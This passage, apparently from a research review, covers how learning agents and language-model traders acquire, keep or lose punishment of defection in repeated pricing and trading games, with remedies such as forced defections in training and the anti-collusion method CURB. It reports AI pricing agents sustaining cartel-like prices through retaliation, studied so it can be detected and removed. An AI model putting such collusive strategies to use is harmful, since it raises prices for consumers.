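Tran and Yu also trained the model against a scripted rival that always charged the model's price from the previous period. Undercutting this rival gains customers for only one period, because the rival matches the cut in the next. The model learned to charge about the monopoly price. When they trained it to value only the current period, it undercut the rival until prices reached the competitive level, so the prospect of a matching cut explains the high price.

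The trained model was then paired with a copy of itself. Both copies charged exactly 2.00, twice their cost, in every period and earned 1.50 times the competitive profit. When the test forced one copy to cut its price by 10%, the other did not respond, and the cut gained the deviating copy 39% of one period's competitive profit. This happened in all three training runs, except that in one the other copy responded negligibly.

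Like the earlier agent that trained only with TFT partners, the model had learned not to defect against partners that punish, but it had not learned to punish defection. Neither had ever met an unprovoked defection. However, copies of a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, did not sustain the high price. They gradually undercut each other until their prices fell below the competitive level, and they did not punish price cuts either.

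Only a forced price cut distinguishes some of these agents. Copies of a model trained against a rival that cheats also charged 2.00 and earned 1.49 times the competitive profit, but they matched a 10% price cut in full.

### Language models that received only a prompt

Untrained models rarely punished unless told to. Tran and Yu ran 140 tests on language-model traders, some of them trained, that had no instructions to punish. The response was clearly above zero in only two tests, and chance alone would produce about three. When traders could see each other's orders, a typical test could have detected a response less than a fifth as large as that of a trader told to punish.

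The one exception in the pricing game was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. After a 10% price cut, it lowered its own price by 1.01 per unit of the cut, against a baseline of 0.37. A version that considered only the current period lowered its price by 0.45 per unit, close to its own baseline of 0.40.

Punishment did not reliably lead to high prices. Only two of GPT-5.2's eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. One of those two sessions settled at 1.81, the price in the worked example. When Tran and Yu rebuilt that session and forced six price cuts, the partner matched every one.

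They then rebuilt the session with the same prices, history and written plans, but changed one sentence of the objective to tell the model to maximize only its current profit. Although the plans still included an instruction to match price cuts, the model now responded by 0.40 per unit, about what a best response would be, so the change had removed the punishment.

A model's text about punishment is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it punishes. GPT-5.2 did retaliate, and 46% of its responses mentioned price wars or retaliation, whereas the open models did not retaliate even though up to 16% of their responses mentioned them.

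### Punishment at the end of training

Better evidence that punishment can last comes from agents that still punish after defections have become rare, such as the Q-learners in Tran and Yu's pricing market. After 2.5 million periods, only about one price in 22,000 was random, yet the partner still answered a forced price cut with a larger one, and the forced cut lost money. This is expected, because a Q-table keeps entries that the agent does not use.

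Unused responses change more easily in neural networks, so the trading agents Koulouris and Campajola studied are a harder test. Two agents each have to sell 100 units of the same asset in ten steps. Selling lowers the price for both, and each agent sees the price and its own past trades but not its partner's. The agents sell slowly at first, which avoids driving the price down early. All ten pairs had lower selling costs than the competitive benchmark.

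Koulouris and Campajola looked for a defection worth testing by training new agents against a seller that always followed the learned average schedule. The new agents found a more profitable schedule. The researchers then forced one agent in the original pairs to make only the first trade of this new schedule. Its partner sold more in steps 2 to 5, which lowered the price while the deviator still had units to sell.

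They compared two quantities:

- G, the deviator's gain if its partner keeps to the usual schedule;
- H, the deviator's loss when its partner is free to respond.

The response deters the defection if H is at least as large as G. H was larger than G in all 10,000 comparisons, which covered ten pairs, with each member deviating in turn, and 500 repetitions of each case. The repetitions were almost identical because the market had hardly any noise, so the evidence is closer to ten independent results than to 10,000.

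Self-protection alone does not seem to explain the partner's response. An agent might sell faster to protect itself from a falling price, and this comparison does not use a best response as its baseline, but Koulouris and Campajola found other schedules that would have earned the partner more while harming the deviator less.

The decline in defections after about episode 18,000 of 40,000 also fits successful deterrence. However, the researchers forced the defection only on the final agents. The result shows that punishment was still strong enough to deter defection at the end of training, but the agents might have punished more severely at episode 18,000.

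#### Testing at several points during training

Frick did test agents at several points. Frick used soft actor-critic, a method in which one neural network estimates the value of each price and another chooses prices. Across 100 pairs of agents, profits after 50,000 periods averaged about 30% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Frick then stopped the learning, let each pair settle for 50 periods, and forced one agent to charge the price that would maximize its profit in that period.

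| Periods of training | Share of forced defections that did not pay |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 41% |
| 20,000 | 32% |
| 30,000 | 29% |
| 40,000 | 31% |
| 50,000 | 36% |

The fall from 41% to 29% has a simpler explanation than a loss of punishment. At 10,000 periods, prices were still close to the competitive level, where a defector gains little even if nobody punishes it. By 50,000 periods, some pairs had learned to charge high prices and punish price cuts, typically with one period of low prices followed by a gradual return to high ones.

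Most of the profitable defections gained very little, often only hundredths of a percent, but these figures are averages over 100 periods. An average gain of 0.02% equals about 2% of one period's profit, which is small but not negligible.

The learning method also made a difference. Frick found that agents trained with PPO, the method that Koulouris and Campajola used, closed more than 80% of the gap to monopoly profits in about 5,000 periods, but did so by charging high prices whatever their rival did. The studies differed in their markets, their agents' memories and many other details, so one cannot tell from the algorithm alone whether its agents will punish.

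### Lost, never acquired or retained

A test at the end of training shows whether an agent punishes at that point. If the agent does not, only an earlier test or a record of its training can show whether it ever did.

| Agents | Response to the forced defection | Most likely history |
|---|---|---|
| Language models after self-play | None | Never acquired |
| Language models trained against tit-for-tat | None | Never acquired |
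| Q-learners in the trading market | None in the main version | Probably never acquired |
| Q-learners in the pricing market | Larger than the cut | Retained |
| Koulouris and Campajola's trading agents | Enough to remove the gain | Retained |
| Frick's pricing agents | The defection did not pay in 36% of tests | Retained in some; unclear in the rest |
| GPT-5.2 with a prompt | A full match | Present, but its origin is unknown |
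| A language model trained against a cheating rival, then in self-play | Still a match, but a shorter one | Partly lost |

The last case is the only one in which researchers measured an effective punishment and then watched it weaken. Tran and Yu took a model whose copies matched price cuts and trained it for another 50 rounds in self-play. Before this training, a 10% cut cost the deviator 18% of a period's competitive profit. Afterwards, the same cut earned it 8%.

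The copies still charged 2.00 and still matched the cut in the next period, but the lower prices no longer lasted. Eight periods after the cut, the partner's price was lower by only 10% of the cut, compared with 77% previously. A larger cut, of about 16%, still lost money.

During the extra training, every sampled answer earned the same reward, so the model could learn nothing from rewards. Only the entropy bonus was still changing the network, and it presumably altered the unused response through shared parameters. The punishment weakened, as one would expect if unused punishment can decay while cooperation looks unchanged. However, this was a single training run, and the punishment had been only just strong enough to begin with.

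Frick's longer simulations used soft actor-critic, which keeps learning from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. Agents that had learned to punish tended not to forget it until the buffer contained only identical experiences. As in the repaired Go program, old encounters seem to protect a response as long as they stay in the training data.

Trained agents can therefore lose punishment, but most of the punishment missing in these studies was probably never learned. To find out whether an agent lost punishment or never learned it, one would force the same defection on copies saved at several stages of its training. Each copy should start from the same prices, because a change in the agent's usual price can alter the result even if its responses have stayed the same.

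### Defections that a single test can miss

An agent may punish large defections but not small ones. In one pair that Frick mapped in detail, both agents returned to their high price after a small deviation. After a larger one, they moved to a price close to the competitive level and stayed there. The matching copies in Tran and Yu's study likewise deterred cuts of 20% but not of 5%. They charged more than a monopolist would, so a small cut was profitable even when the partner matched it. A defector could therefore gain a little at a time through small cuts, and a test with one large cut would not reveal this.

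A one-round defection may not show how an agent responds to a longer one. TF2T ignores a single defection but stops cooperating after two in a row, so a one-round test would mistake it for ALLC. Among the defections that were unprofitable for one period in Frick's final agents, 17% became profitable when the deviator repeated them for five periods, although the gains were again very small. Tran and Yu followed most agents for four to eight periods after the defection, which would miss a punishment that started later.

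An agent's response to a defection can also depend on the situation. Tran and Yu added an irrelevant line, "Reference price: 1.34.", to the prompts of models that they had trained against tit-for-tat. All three models then charged 1.34 in every period instead of the 2.00 they had learned. A test under the training prompt is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave under a different one.

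One remedy is to search for a defection that the agent does not punish, much as researchers searched for weaknesses in KataGo. Koulouris and Campajola trained an agent to find a profitable defection, but against a fixed schedule that could not respond. Training it against the frozen agent being tested could also find weaknesses in the punishment. Frick tried a range of other prices and found that none was more profitable on average than the main defection, but an individual agent could still have a serious weakness at another price.

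The test also requires copying the interaction. If a deployed agent cannot be copied, Tran and Yu suggest testing it in a replica of its market or comparing the effects of defections across similar markets, though the estimates would be less precise.

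## Keeping unused punishment in working order

Punishment decays when nobody's payoff depends on it, so most remedies make payoffs depend on it again. They bring in enough defections, real or staged, for selection or training to favour punishers. Other remedies fix the response in place or rebuild it once defectors arrive. (A standing punishment fund works differently, by fining members who don't pay for punishment.)

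| Remedy | How it helps | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional mistakes | Punishing a mistake pays better than forgiving it | Lost cooperation after each mistake | Helps only strategies that settle disputes quickly |
| Permanent defectors | Punishers lose less to them | Everyone who meets them earns less | Maintains only the responses that these defectors provoke |
| Punishers on demand | Defectors trigger a switch to punishment | Losses before enough punishers appear | The trigger is also unused in quiet times |
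| Harmless rules | Frequent small offences give practice | Punishing acts that hurt nobody | The practice may not carry over |
| Defectors in training | Reward favours punishing them | Extra training | Agents learn the responses they already tend to try |
| Punishment by fixed rule | Training cannot change the rule | Designers have to build a detector for defection | A stubborn defector can outlast it |

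### Mistakes and contrite tit-for-tat

Mistakes produce defections even when nobody wants to defect. Robert Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) that mistakes can make a pure strategy evolutionarily stable if it is the best reply to itself after every sequence of moves. Mistakes make every sequence possible, so a mutant that responds worse than the residents to any of them loses payoff.

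TFT fails this test because retaliating against an accidental defection starts a vendetta. Mistakes therefore select against TFT's punishment instead of maintaining it.

The usual candidate is contrite TFT, which Robert Sugden proposed in 1986. As Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund explain in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (1997), it gives each player a good or bad standing. Cooperating always earns a good standing. Defecting earns a bad one, unless the player was in good standing and the partner was not. Contrite TFT defects only in that last case, where the partner has defected without cause.

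A player that defects by accident is in bad standing. In the next round it cooperates while its partner defects. Both are then in good standing and resume cooperation. The table gives expected totals in the running example if nobody makes another mistake.

| Situation | Contrite TFT's move | Total from following the rule | Total from breaking it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players in good standing | Cooperate | 20 | 18.3 |
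| Only the partner in bad standing | Defect | 21 | 20 |
| Only the player in bad standing | Cooperate | 17 | 15.3 |
| Both players in bad standing | Cooperate | 20 | 18.3 |

No single departure from the rule increases a player's payoff, so no series of departures does either. Only the second row matters for unused punishment. The partner will cooperate in the next round whatever happens, so a player who punishes avoids the loss from cooperating and ends up 1 ahead of a player who forgives.

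Suppose each move goes wrong with probability ε. On average, nine rounds of a game are followed by another, so a contrite player has about 9ε chances per game to gain 1 in this way. If 1% of moves go wrong, contrite TFT earns 0.09 more per game than ALLC. In a population of plain TFT players at the same error rate, TFT earns about 1.2 less than ALLC. Contrite players also lose less to their mistakes, earning about 19.6 per game from each other, compared with 18.3 for TFT players.

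Contrite TFT does not correct mistakes of perception. If one player wrongly believes that the other has defected, it retaliates, and the other sees an unprovoked defection. Boerlijst and colleagues show that the two then take turns defecting, which halves their payoffs in the running example.

Win-stay, lose-shift corrects both kinds of mistake, but with δ = 0.9 it is stable only if b/c exceeds about 2.1. Boerlijst and colleagues also describe Prudent Pavlov, a strategy with simpler rules for standing. It is evolutionarily stable and recovers from both kinds of mistake.

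Mistakes can stabilize defection too, since ALLD also passes Boyd's test. In simulations, though, populations usually ended up cooperating. Boerlijst and colleagues started 100 populations at ALLD, with a 0.1% error rate and a high payoff for defecting against a cooperator. All 100 evolved cooperation, 79 with contrite TFT or close relatives. When that payoff was lower, nine populations got stuck alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

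Mistakes do not stop drift either. In 68 of the 79 contrite populations, the final state was a mixture of strategies resembling contrite TFT, which all earned nearly the same. If a response matters only after two particular mistakes, players need it about once in a million opportunities at a 0.1% error rate, so selection hardly affects it.

### Defectors who never disappear

Some individuals carry genes for cooperation but cannot cooperate, perhaps because they are ill or very young. Biologists call them phenotypic defectors. Selection against genes for defection cannot remove them.

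Lotem, Fishman and Stone (1999), in *Evolution of cooperation between individuals*, proposed that individuals who never return help make cooperation more stable. Sherratt and Roberts (2001) made a similar argument in *The importance of phenotypic defectors in stabilizing reciprocal altruism*. Unconditional cooperators keep helping these individuals, so they do worse than reciprocators.

In the running example, TFT earns 9 more than ALLC against a defector, so if a share d of the population always defects, TFT earns 9d more per game on average. This equals the 9ε advantage from mistakes, because in both cases the punisher keeps the payoff it would lose by cooperating. One per cent of permanent defectors protects TFT about as strongly as a 1% error rate protects contrite TFT.

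Whether 9d is enough depends on the population size N and on how strongly payoffs affect reproduction. If fitness is exp(β × total payoff), selection begins to outweigh chance when N × β × 9d exceeds 1, or

d > 1/(9βN).

| Population size | Share of defectors needed, β = 0.01 | Share needed, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 10,000 | 0.11% | 0.011% |

(The earlier calculations with β = 1 averaged payoffs over ten rounds, so they correspond to the right-hand column.)

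As the population grows, the required share of defectors falls, but the required number stays at about eleven when β = 0.01 and about one when β = 0.1. Punishment can still be lost with this many defectors, because the descendants of a single ALLC mutant are only about 28% less likely to reach 63% of the population than under neutral drift. With ten times as many defectors, they are more than eighty times less likely to reach it.

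Permanent defectors lower everyone's payoff. A TFT player earns 20 from another TFT player and −1 from a defector, so a share d of defectors lowers its average payoff by 21d. With β = 0.01, the defectors needed in a population of 100 reduce payoffs by about 12%, while those needed in a population of 10,000 reduce them by about 0.1%.

Keeping permanent defectors also preserves some parts of punishment better than others. TF2T loses 1.9 to ALLD, so TFT's advantage over TF2T is only 0.9d. Preventing drift from TFT to TF2T takes ten times as many permanent defectors as preventing drift to ALLC. Anyone relying on this remedy should check that the defectors include the kinds the population most needs to resist.

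The remedy fails where each fine lowers the punisher's own payoff, as in the public goods game, because a steady supply of defectors then selects against punishers.

*Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* compares two remedies, phenotypic defectors and partner choice, in simulations where players use others' reputations to decide whether to help them. Adding phenotypic defectors increased cooperation, but letting players choose their partners had a much larger effect, raising cooperation from about 52% to 96%. Careful partner choice also goes unused when every available partner cooperates, so a population could in principle lose it in the same way.

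### Producing punishers when defectors arrive

A population could do without punishers in quiet times if it could produce them fast enough in an emergency. Pal and colleagues model this with a population of ALLC players in which one player switches to ALLD. The population then evolves through a Moran process. While there are at least k defectors, each new offspring of an ALLC player adopts a "rescue strategy" with probability μ. Defectors and rescuers always produce copies of themselves.

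The process ends when everyone uses the same strategy, and the rescue succeeds if that strategy is ALLC. Pal and colleagues use an endless game with rare mistakes, 100 players, b = 5 and c = 1. Without a rescue strategy, a single defector takes over about 65% of the time.

Of all 16 deterministic strategies that use only the outcome of the last round, TFT restored ALLC most reliably, followed by firm-but-fair. Win-stay, lose-shift also drove out defectors, but then often replaced ALLC. TFT doesn't replace ALLC in this way because repeated retaliation between two TFT players halves their payoff, so selection favours ALLC once the defectors have gone. A poor rescue strategy, such as the opposite of TFT, made a takeover by ALLD more likely than it was with no rescue.

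An intermediate mutation rate works best. If the rate is too low, too few rescuers appear, and if it is too high, the population may end up with TFT instead of ALLC. The second problem disappears if rescuers can mutate back to ALLC after the defectors have died out.

Every strategy did worse when rescue began only after 25 defectors had appeared, and only TFT could still make restoration almost certain.

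The search over strategies that choose partly at random found the same basic design. The best rescuers always cooperate with ALLC and always defect against ALLD. How much they should earn against each other depends on the mutation rate. High earnings help them eliminate defectors, but also make it harder for ALLC to replace them afterwards.

#### The best mutation rate

For a very large population, Pal and colleagues derive an optimal rate. In this version, ALLC players turn into TFT players at a constant rate, whether or not there are any defectors. The rate that leaves the most ALLC players in a stable population without defectors is

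μ₁ = b(1 − √(1 + c²/(b − c)²)) + c²/(b − c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, μ₁ is about 0.146. At that rate, the population settles at about 62% ALLC and 38% TFT, and any defectors die out. At lower rates, defectors persist alongside the other two strategies. At higher rates, defectors still die out, but fewer ALLC players remain.

This rate is on the same scale as payoffs per round and far above the mutation rates of about 0.001 in earlier examples, so it is better understood as a deliberate supply of punishers than as occasional copying errors. Supplying them also lowers the average payoff to about 1.85 per round, compared with 2 for ALLC alone, because of mistakes among TFT players.

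The version with a trigger has a different weakness. Pal and colleagues keep the trigger fixed, but if it could mutate, it could drift away just as TFT does, because until a defector arrives, players whose offspring would switch to TFT earn the same as players whose offspring would not. An organization that plans to appoint enforcers only in an emergency has a similar problem, and should test from time to time that it can still appoint them.

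### Practice on harmless rules

Rules against harmless behaviour can give people practice in punishing. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019) argued in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* that such "silly rules" make a system of norms more robust, because people don't have to wait for a serious offence to see whether others enforce rules.

Köster and colleagues (2022) tested a related idea on reinforcement learners in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Their agents foraged for berries, some of which were poisonous with a delayed effect. The agents were better at learning to avoid the poison when others punished them for eating it. Adding a rule against a harmless berry improved overall rewards further, because it gave the agents more practice in enforcement.

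The earlier example with weight decay suggests how much practice an agent might need. If only 0.02% of its experience follows a defection, the probability that it punishes settles at about 62%. If another 0.17% followed violations of a harmless rule, the probability would settle at about 88%, provided that the agent uses the same parameters for both kinds of offence and gains equally from punishing each.

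Neither condition is guaranteed. An agent that can tell the offences apart may keep punishing the harmless one and lose its response to the serious one. Punishing a harmless act may also bring the punisher no benefit, in which case designers have to reward the punishment.

Such rewards can go wrong. One method compared in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) has agents learn a group's norms and rewards them for punishing violations. In a game where two agents collect coins and harm each other by taking coins of the other's colour, both agents ended up punishing every action, and neither learned to collect coins. A harmless rule therefore needs a check on mistaken punishment as well as a reward for correct punishment.

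### Putting defectors into training

The direct way to teach an agent to punish is to train it against partners that defect. In the earlier example of a small neural network, defections had to make up about 0.57% of experience to maintain punishment against weight decay. Playing one training game in 160 against ALLD would supply enough defections. The agent earns −1 instead of 20 in those games, which lowers its average payoff per game by only about 0.13.

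These games need to continue until training ends, because punishment may fade once they stop. An agent deployed with fixed parameters cannot lose the response this way, although the response may become outdated.

#### What a cheating rival teaches

Tran and Yu tried this remedy in their pricing market. They trained small language models against a scripted rival that charged the monopoly price in about half of the periods and undercut it by 10–25% in the rest. An agent could stop the undercutting for ten periods by starting a price war, which meant charging at least 0.1 less than both the competitive price and the rival's reduced price.

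All nine models trained this way learned to match the rival's last price, and none learned to start a price war. Matching was profitable because the rival returned to the monopoly price after each cut, so by the time an agent matched the cut, it was undercutting the rival. Any deterrence was a by-product of learning to profit from a cheater.

When Tran and Yu paired each model with a copy of itself, seven of the nine pairs kept prices high, and the other two undercut each other into a price war. In four of the seven, matching was enough to make a 10% price cut unprofitable, though only narrowly in two of them.

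Early in an episode, a price war would have earned the agent more than matching the rival's last price, by about one period's competitive profit. But the training method, GRPO, can only reinforce answers that the model produces, and each model tried a price war 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating. Matching was easier to discover because the rival's last price appeared in the prompt.

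Tabular Q-learners, which try every price, learned the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but needed thirty times as much experience as the language models. With the same amount, they learned it in only one of 50.

#### Forcing the agent to punish

Tran and Yu therefore made the model punish during training. They replaced one in ten of its responses to cheating with a price war and updated the model as if it had chosen that response. All four models trained this way learned to start price wars themselves, in 30–58% of their responses to cheating.

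The next table gives the number of runs with each result. Except in the last row, the agents are versions of the language model Qwen3-0.6B trained with GRPO.

| Training | Runs | Learned the price war | Copies kept prices high | Copies made a 10% cut unprofitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating rival | 9 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Other kinds of cheating rival | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Price war forced in 10% of responses | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
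| Price war forced in 3% of responses | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Random prices forced instead | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Price war forced but left out of the update | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheating rival, tabular Q-learners | 50 | 49 | 14 | 10 |

Copies that had learned the price war did not always use it against each other. In three of the four main runs, the models used it mostly in situations like those where Tran and Yu had forced it, such as after a cut from the monopoly price or early in a session. The copies settled at about twice their cost, a price that the cheating rival never charged. At that price, they answered a cut by matching it once, so a 10% cut was profitable. Only one pair responded with a price war there, and every cut that Tran and Yu tried against that pair lost money.

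There were too few runs to establish that forcing is worse than training against a cheater. The results suggest that defections in training should start from the situations in which the agents will eventually cooperate. One could train the agents, see where they settle, add defections from that point, and then repeat the forced deviation test, since the agents may settle somewhere else after further training.

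### Punishment by a fixed rule

Designers can also write the punishment rule themselves, so that agents don't have to learn to punish. In Tang and colleagues' method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, agents learn how to act in the game, but a formula determines when they punish and how severely.

The method first trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would most reduce an agent's own reward. An action counts as a defection if the network gives it more than an equal share of the probability. The more harmful the action, the more reward punishment takes from both the defector and the punisher. Tang and colleagues then freeze the network so that later training cannot weaken its ability to recognize defection.

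The probability of punishing depends on whether punishment has worked. The method divides time into windows and counts a window as a failure if another agent's defections have not fallen compared with the previous window, or remain close to their past average. The probability is

p = 1 − (failed windows/all windows so far).

A window never counts as a failure if defections are below a small threshold. Without this exception, a long period of cooperation would look like a series of failures, because defections that are already near zero cannot fall much further.

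Disuse therefore strengthens punishment under this rule. If three of the first ten windows were failures, p is 0.7, and it rises to 0.85 after ten more windows with almost no defections.

Stubborn defectors can exploit the same formula. If an agent keeps defecting at a constant rate, nearly every window is a failure and p falls towards zero. The punisher then loses less payoff on fines that have no effect, but a defector that persists long enough will face almost no punishment.

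In the public goods game described earlier, where defecting saves 0.4, four punishers can deter it with fines above 0.1 each. In simulations, all agents cooperated when the fine was at least 0.3, even when imposing it cost as much as 1.4. With a fine of 0.2, all agents cooperated only when imposing it cost 0.4 or less.

In a game where four agents share the benefits of clearing snow, removing the detector cut the group's total reward from about 120 to 32, while removing the adjustment of the probability p made almost no difference. But these totals leave out the fines and the reward lost by imposing them, so they do not show how much the adjustment saved.

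A frozen detector can recognize only the kinds of defection it learned to predict. If partners later find new ways to cheat, the punishment rule will still work as designed but fail to punish that cheating, so the detector needs testing against new kinds of defection.

### Training retaliation away

Sometimes the aim is to remove punishment, as when sellers use it to keep prices high. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) presents CURB, a method that removes retaliation from learning agents.

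CURB compares how an agent acts after its rival defects with how it acts after its rival cooperates. It measures the difference by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each action. The distance is 0 if the agent acts the same way in both cases and 1 if its actions never overlap. CURB subtracts λ times this distance from the agent's reward in every round.

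In the donation game, TFT has a distance of 1, while ALLC and ALLD have a distance of 0. The penalty therefore works like the upkeep costs discussed earlier, but can be much larger. Sivachandran and Paleja used penalties of up to half of a firm's monopoly profit.

Removing retaliation alone does not bring prices down. Two sellers might both charge the monopoly price whatever the other does, like a pair of ALLC players. CURB therefore also trains agents on invented experiences in which an agent undercuts its rival and the rival doesn't retaliate, so the agent learns that undercutting is profitable. In effect, CURB deliberately reproduces the collapse from TFT to ALLC to ALLD.

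Sivachandran and Paleja tested CURB on Q-learners in the pricing market that Calvano and colleagues used. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit, agents without CURB scored 0.88 on average. With λ = 0.2, CURB lowered the average to 0.003. The penalty alone had a partial effect, and the invented experiences alone had almost none. CURB also greatly reduced collusion among agents that used neural networks, and among three sellers when λ was 0.5.

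A forced deviation test confirmed that the penalty had removed retaliation. When the researchers made one untreated agent cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices recovered within a few periods. After training with the penalty alone, the other agent did not respond to the cut.

Sivachandran and Paleja also prove that, for two agents and a large enough λ, learning cannot settle at an equilibrium that depends on punishment. For two grim players in the running example, the formula gives a required penalty of about 8.9 per round, more than four times what each earns by cooperating. The experiments succeeded with much smaller penalties, but the proof does not cover penalties that small.

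The same measure could help preserve punishment. A fall in the distance during training would be a sign that an agent was beginning to treat defectors and cooperators alike. Designers could also reward a larger distance instead of penalizing it, but they would have to check which group the agent treated better, because an agent that treated defectors better than cooperators would also score well. Sivachandran and Paleja did not test either use.

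The measure is limited for both purposes because the experiments estimate the distance from the last 500 rounds of play, whereas the proof uses an agent's full policy. If nobody undercuts during those rounds, they contain no evidence of how the agent would respond to undercutting. A threat that nobody triggers can therefore go unpenalized, and its loss would go unnoticed unless someone forced a defection.
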